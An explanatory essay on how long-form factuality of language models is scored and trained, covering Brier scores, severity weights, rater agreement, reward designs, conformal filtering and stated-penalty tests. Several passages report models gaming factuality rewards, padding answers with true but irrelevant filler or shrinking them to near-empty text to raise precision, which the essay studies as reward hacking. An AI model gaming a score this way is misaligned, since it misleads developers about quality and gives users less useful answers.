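Suppose a model gives Varden's birth year as 1922 with 60% confidence. The error is 0.36, compared with 1 for stating the same year as a certainty. If the year had been right, the 60% claim would have had an error of 0.16. For a claim that has a probability r of being true, the average error is

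**(c − r)² + r(1 − r),**

which is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right. At r = 60%, stating 60% gives an average of 0.24 and stating 100% gives 0.40. In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward that combined this score with correctness.

Most hedges in ordinary prose are words, however, and people attach different numbers to "probably". A false claim hedged with "probably" has an error of 0.36 if the word means 60%, and 0.64 if it means 80%. Stating numbers everywhere would solve this but make the prose harder to read, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

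Multiplying a Brier score by a weight for seriousness can also give odd results. If the invented conviction has a weight of 5 and the model gives it a 20% chance, the loss is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, which is less than the loss of 1 for a wrong middle name stated as certain. But a biography that reports a one-in-five chance that Varden was a fraudster could still ruin her reputation. The Brier score measures how well a model represents its own uncertainty, so an evaluator who cares about harm needs to consider separately what a reader would do with the claim.

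A similar problem arises in judging how well a source supports a claim. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a study of notes from a rehabilitation ward, uses a middle grade for deductions, which go beyond the source without being inventions. Of 1,190 phrases, 9.0% were hallucinations and 19.7% were deductions. Counting deductions as full errors would more than triple the error rate, to 28.7%.

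### How far people agree

Weights are useful only if different people grade the same error alike. Rawte and colleagues had three graduate students label a tenth of the annotated material. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was lowest for severity:

| What the students judged | Prompts from news tweets | Prompts from false claims |
|---|---|---|
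| Orientation, such as whether the text departs from the facts | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Category, such as a wrong place or an invented person | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Degree (mild, moderate or alarming) | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Bekhouche and colleagues also found less agreement on finer distinctions, though they didn't grade severity. Kappa, a similar measure, was 0.92 between an expert and a reviewer on whether an answer contained an error, and 0.80 on which of 22 types the error was. These figures may overstate agreement, because the reviewers checked labels the experts had already assigned.

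Anderson and colleagues report that their two clinicians' harm ratings were within one point of each other for 98.1% of the key facts. This is a lenient test, because two people choosing at random among the five whole numbers from 0 to 4 would pass it 52% of the time. Facts recorded correctly in a note probably also count as agreement, and they made up about three quarters of the total. If so, the clinicians could have differed by two or more points on as many as 7% of the actual errors. They had also practised together on two of the 14 cases. The result suggests that two trained people with a shared scale can grade harm fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that other clinicians would give the same grades.

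Larger groups disagree even about simpler questions. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 clinicians and other health workers judged whether each item in 30 summaries was correct, without grading severity. The median kappa between pairs of raters was 0.36, and they agreed least about medication, where mistakes can be especially dangerous. The median is low partly because kappa falls when nearly all answers are "yes". Asgari and colleagues publish no agreement figure for their split between major and minor errors, so it is unclear how much their 44% depends on who did the grading.

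### Whose weights

The argument for weighting errors is that people care about their consequences. No hospital would treat a missing allergy and a misspelled street name as equally serious, and a developer trying to reduce a simple error count may focus on errors that are easy to fix and do little harm. Counting every error equally is also a choice of weights, and usually a worse one than roughly dividing errors into major and minor.

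Errors are hard to rank by seriousness because their harm depends on the reader and the purpose. A wrong birth year for Varden hardly matters in an essay about her chemistry, but it could lead a genealogist to the wrong family. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess answers about their own papers, and found that even specialists in related fields prioritized different types of error. One expert objected that an accurate account of tests on a microphone array left out the test that had taught the team most. Someone who didn't know the team's history could not have known that the omission mattered.

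Kalai and colleagues similarly write that an ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a strong objection to using a single set of weights for a general-purpose chatbot, but a weaker one in a field such as clinical documentation, where the readers and the purpose are known.

Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by publishing the number of errors in each grade before combining them. Readers can then apply their own weights, or see how extreme the weights would have to be to change the result. For example, of the two prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested, one produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first is preferable only if a major hallucination is more than ten times as bad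 as a major omission.

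## What each way of scoring rewards

Developers choose between models by their scores and often train on those scores directly, so a scoring rule affects what models write as well as how they rank. In a long answer, much of this effect depends on how the rule treats doubtful claims. Suppose a model has drafted part of a biography of Ilse Varden, the invented chemist, and could add one more claim with probability p of being true. Some scoring rules reward adding the claim, and others reward leaving it out.

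### When to include a doubtful claim

Assume that the model's probabilities are accurate and that it aims for the highest expected score.

If only a flawless answer earns credit, a draft's expected score is the probability Q that it contains no errors. Adding an independent claim that is correct with probability p changes the expected score to Q × p, so adding any doubtful claim lowers it.

If the score is the share of claims that are true, a draft with n claims, of which s are true on average, has an expected score of s/n. Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes this to (s + p)/(n + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than s/n. A model that maximizes its expected score therefore states only its surest claim, because any other claim would lower the average.

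A score can also give +1 for each true claim and −L for each false one. A new claim that is true with probability p then adds p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive if p is greater than L/(1 + L), regardless of the rest of the draft. If the score only counts false claims, a new claim can worsen it but never improve it, so the best answer is an empty one.

F1@K, which combines precision with recall up to K correct claims, rewards added claims more readily. Its expected value is 2s/(n + K) as long as the answer has no more than K true claims. A new claim raises this value if p is greater than s/(n + K), half the current score. Since the score cannot exceed 1, any claim more likely true than false helps until the answer reaches K true claims.

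The last column of this table applies each rule to a model that could state five claims, with probabilities of 99%, 95%, 80%, 60% and 30%.

| Score for the answer | Include a claim if | Claims in the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if flawless, otherwise 0 | it is certain | None |
| Share of true claims | p > current average | The 99% claim |
| F1@10 | p > half the current score | All five |
| +1 if true, −1 if false | p > 1/2 | The first four |
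| +1 if true, −3 if false | p > 3/4 | The first three |
| Minus the number of false claims | it is certain | None |

These rules are an original derivation from the definitions, except that Kalai and colleagues give the L/(1 + L) threshold for single questions.

The first row assumes that an empty answer counts as flawless. If an empty answer scores zero instead, the best answer is the 99% claim alone. The all-or-nothing score also does little to discourage further errors in an answer that is probably already wrong. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being true lowers the expected score by 47.5 points out of 100 when the draft is 95% likely to be flawless, but by only 6.5 points when it is 13% likely to be.

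### Training on a yes/no reward

All-or-nothing scoring should therefore make a model say as little as possible, but it can work well as a training reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models on questions that people had asked chatbots. For each answer, their program retrieved passages from web pages, and a larger model compared the whole answer with those passages. The reward was 0 if the larger model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earned 1, as did a false claim that the passages did not address.

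They compared this with a graded reward, the share of supported claims according to VeriScore. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| | Before training | Graded reward | Yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

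The yes/no reward was slightly better at reducing false claims in long answers and much better at preserving quality. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model dropped about 16 false claims per biography. On PopQA, a set of short questions about lesser-known facts, the model declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%.

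The model kept answering because the training also penalised it for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, maximising the reward minus β times this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A yes/no reward multiplies the probability of every flawless answer by the same factor. If the original model was twice as likely to write one flawless biography as another, it still is after training, however detailed each one is.

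Answers still get shorter on average, because short answers are more often flawless. For example, if half of the original model's biographies make 10 claims and half make 40, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, then 82% of the flawless biographies are short. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model shortened its answers much more and they became uninformative, as the inclusion rule would suggest.

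The yes/no and graded rewards differ in what they check as well as in how they score. The yes/no reward looks for contradictions in the whole answer, while the graded reward looks for support for each claim. Two further experiments help to separate these differences. When the contradiction checker rated answers from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes/no verdict, the model moved towards styles that the checker preferred. Turning the graded reward into a yes/no one, with a cut-off at 50% of claims supported, also lowered the quality of answers. A yes/no reward thus seems to help only when paired with a suitable check. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training once a model had lost more than 10% on any general test, which probably explains part of why the models kept their skills.

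### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

A graded reward can work better if it also pays for relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they first released in August 2025, used this reward for an answer with n claims, S of them supported:

**S/(n + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μR.**

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the one the original model gives, and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with different weights λ and μ. These are averages over six sets of prompts, with GPT-4o judging how often the new answer was better than the original model's:

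| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

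Without the relevance term, the model with the highest precision also gave the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. Its score had risen because it gave general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It correctly called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed facts about immigration law.

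Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so λ is zero. The reward still slightly favours detail because of the 1 in the denominator. At 80% precision, an answer with 4 claims earns 0.64 from the first term and one with 39 claims earns 0.78. With the detail term added, a claim can be more doubtful and still raise the reward. If an answer has 30 claims, 20 of them supported, a new claim needs a 65% chance of support to raise the reward when λ is zero, but only 56% when λ is 0.1 and the logarithm is natural.

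These results also cast doubt on whether yes/no rewards are better than graded ones in general. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their graded reward as VeriScore alone, without a separate relevance term. It may have failed for the same reason as the precision-only reward here, so comparing yes/no rewards with the full reward would be fairer.

Another remedy is to decide in advance which details an answer gets credit for including. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled the original model eight times per question and made a checklist of the important claims that Wikipedia supported. Part of the reward is the share of this checklist that an answer covers, so off-topic facts do not raise that part. True filler can still raise another part, which is the average estimated truthfulness of all the answer's claims. On four sets of prompts,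 this approach gave the best balance of precision and recall, while training on FActScore alone consistently lowered recall.

### Five methods on one model

Most of these gains were reported by the researchers who proposed the methods, using their own models and tests. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, first in their original setups and then all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of the five, FactGRPO, uses the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. None of the five uses the yes/no reward.

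None of the five reproduced in full. For FLAME, for example, precision on biographies was higher than in the original paper (54.2% versus 47.9%), but judges preferred its answers to those of a comparison model only 37.7% of the time, instead of 51.2%. On the shared model, the biography results were:

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported | Precision | Precision counting only relevant claims as correct |
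|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it writes a sentence or less, which is also the best strategy when answers are scored by the share of their claims that are true. Its reward was designed for short questions with a known answer. On another set of prompts, its precision was 10.1% if answers without any claims counted as zero and 78.1% if they were left out, so the way these answers are counted can decide the ranking. FactGRPO made a small but statistically significant gain in F1 on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342, after irrelevant claims were filtered out.

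Amatya and colleagues also found that the FactGRPO reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, even with its relevance term switched on. They report such filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and call this reward hacking. But 36% was the lowest share among the methods that answer at length, and the highest was 46%. These figures therefore do not show that training on the reward produced more filler.

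The study is also weaker evidence against FactGRPO than its headline result suggests. Amatya and colleagues gave the method about a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They trained each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. The study is stronger evidence that measured precision depends on the source used to check facts. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points, far more than the difference between any two methods that answer at length.

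### Deleting claims until the answer is probably right

A developer can also leave the model alone and filter its answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to guarantee how often a new prediction will be right. Their method works as follows:

1. Split each answer into claims and give each claim a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five other answers to the same question.
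2. Have people check the claims in a sample of n answers. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true, and stays so at any higher cut-off.
3. Sort these n cut-offs and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of an error.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below the chosen cut-off.

With 50 checked answers and a target of 80%, the filter uses the 41st lowest cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions relative to the other 50. The chance that the filter's cut-off is high enough is therefore 41/51, or about 80.4%. This holds however poor the confidence scores are, but poor scores make the filter delete more.

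On biographies by GPT-4, the method raised the share of flawless answers from about 25% to about 80% while keeping roughly half of the claims. The guarantee is demanding because it covers the whole answer. For an answer with 20 independent claims to be flawless 90% of the time, each claim needs about a 99.5% chance of being true. A score that gives +1 for a true claim and −L for a false one would require this much certainty only if L were about 190.

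The guarantee is also an average over questions. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the filter to biographies and found that it failed more often for people whose Wikipedia pages get few visits. Their version adjusts the cut-off to the subject, keeping fewer claims about obscure people and more about popular ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also offers guarantees for separate groups, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the cut-off to each prompt.

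Filtering can remove most of an answer. On medical questions with a 90% target, Cherian and colleagues kept only 24% of claims with the original scores and 39% with a better combination of scores. So they also tried keeping at least 70% of the claims in most answers and reporting the probability that the result is flawless. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the entire answer, while a 63% guarantee left it nearly intact. The longer answer with the lower guarantee seems more useful than a near-empty one, provided readers see the number and take it seriously.

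#### Guarantees that allow some errors

Other variants tolerate some errors. For biographies, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims, because their confidence scores predicted truth less well there than on medical questions. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least a given share of the remaining claims is true. They found that it kept only a little more text.

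Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the average share of false claims instead. This is mathematically harder because deleting a claim can raise the share. If two of ten claims are false, deleting a true one raises it from 20% to 22%. Deleting a claim can never introduce an error into a flawless answer, however. The standard method moves from lenient cut-offs towards strict ones and stops at the first that meets the target, which is unsafe if a stricter cut-off can be worse. Prinster and colleagues start from the strict end and stop before the average first exceeds the target. Their guarantee requires further assumptions about the procedure's stability under small changes in the data. On medical questions, their method kept more true claims than existing methods.

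Limiting the average share of false claims to 10% is a much weaker guarantee than a 90% chance that an answer is flawless, since a system could meet the limit with two false claims in every answer of 20. A 90% chance of a flawless answer also guarantees the 10% limit, because flawless answers add nothing to the average and the other 10% of answers can at worst be entirely false. The two are easy to confuse, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that its 90% target is not a share of claims.

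### Stating the penalty in the question

With every score so far, the model can learn the penalty for an error only through training. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer loses L points, the threshold for answering is t = L/(1 + L), the same as for a single claim in a biography. Giving a credit of t for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and they used this version because it is easier to understand.

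In February 2026, they tested four models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree, and if they don't, it abstains. In this table, the first number in each cell is the average score without this check and the second is the score with it:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated (L = 0) | Penalty stated (L = 1) |
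|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question did not state the rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The published scores imply that the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and lowered its accuracy by 7 points. When the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Part of this improvement is by design, since at L = 0 the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

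The models responded to the stated penalty, but not enough. With L = 1 and no check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At L = 3 and L = 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, so a model could do well on this test and still guess too often in ordinary use.

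#### Extending the test to long answers

Each SimpleQA question has one short answer, so a model only has to decide whether to give it. The simplest extension to a whole biography would keep the same three outcomes, with 1 point for a text with no false claims, −L for a text with any, and 0 for declining. If L is 1 and each claim the model could include has an independent 95% chance of being true, a biography with a single claim has the highest expected score. A text with 20 such claims has only a 36% chance of being entirely true, and its expected score is −0.28.

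Scoring each claim separately, with zero points for an omission, would restore the threshold of L/(1 + L). It would also reward filler, because at L = 9 nine trivial truths offset the penalty for one falsehood. The test would therefore need a list of facts that can earn credit, while still penalising false claims about anything else. The question would have to define what counts as one claim, since an evaluator who splits a sentence into three claims triples the points it can gain or lose. It could also set a higher L for more serious errors.

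The consistency check would also need to change. Two long drafts of a biography rarely agree on everything, so a model that abstained at any disagreement would almost never answer. It could instead delete the claims its drafts disagree on, much as Mohri and Hashimoto do.

Grading errors would shift the thresholds. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A claim with probability p of being true then passes with probability 0.98p + 0.30(1 − p). At L = 1, the threshold for including a claim falls from 50% to about 29%, so a model that maximises its score would state many claims that are probably false. At L = 99, even a claim that is certainly true would lower the expected score, because the 2% risk of a wrong rejection outweighs the possible gain.
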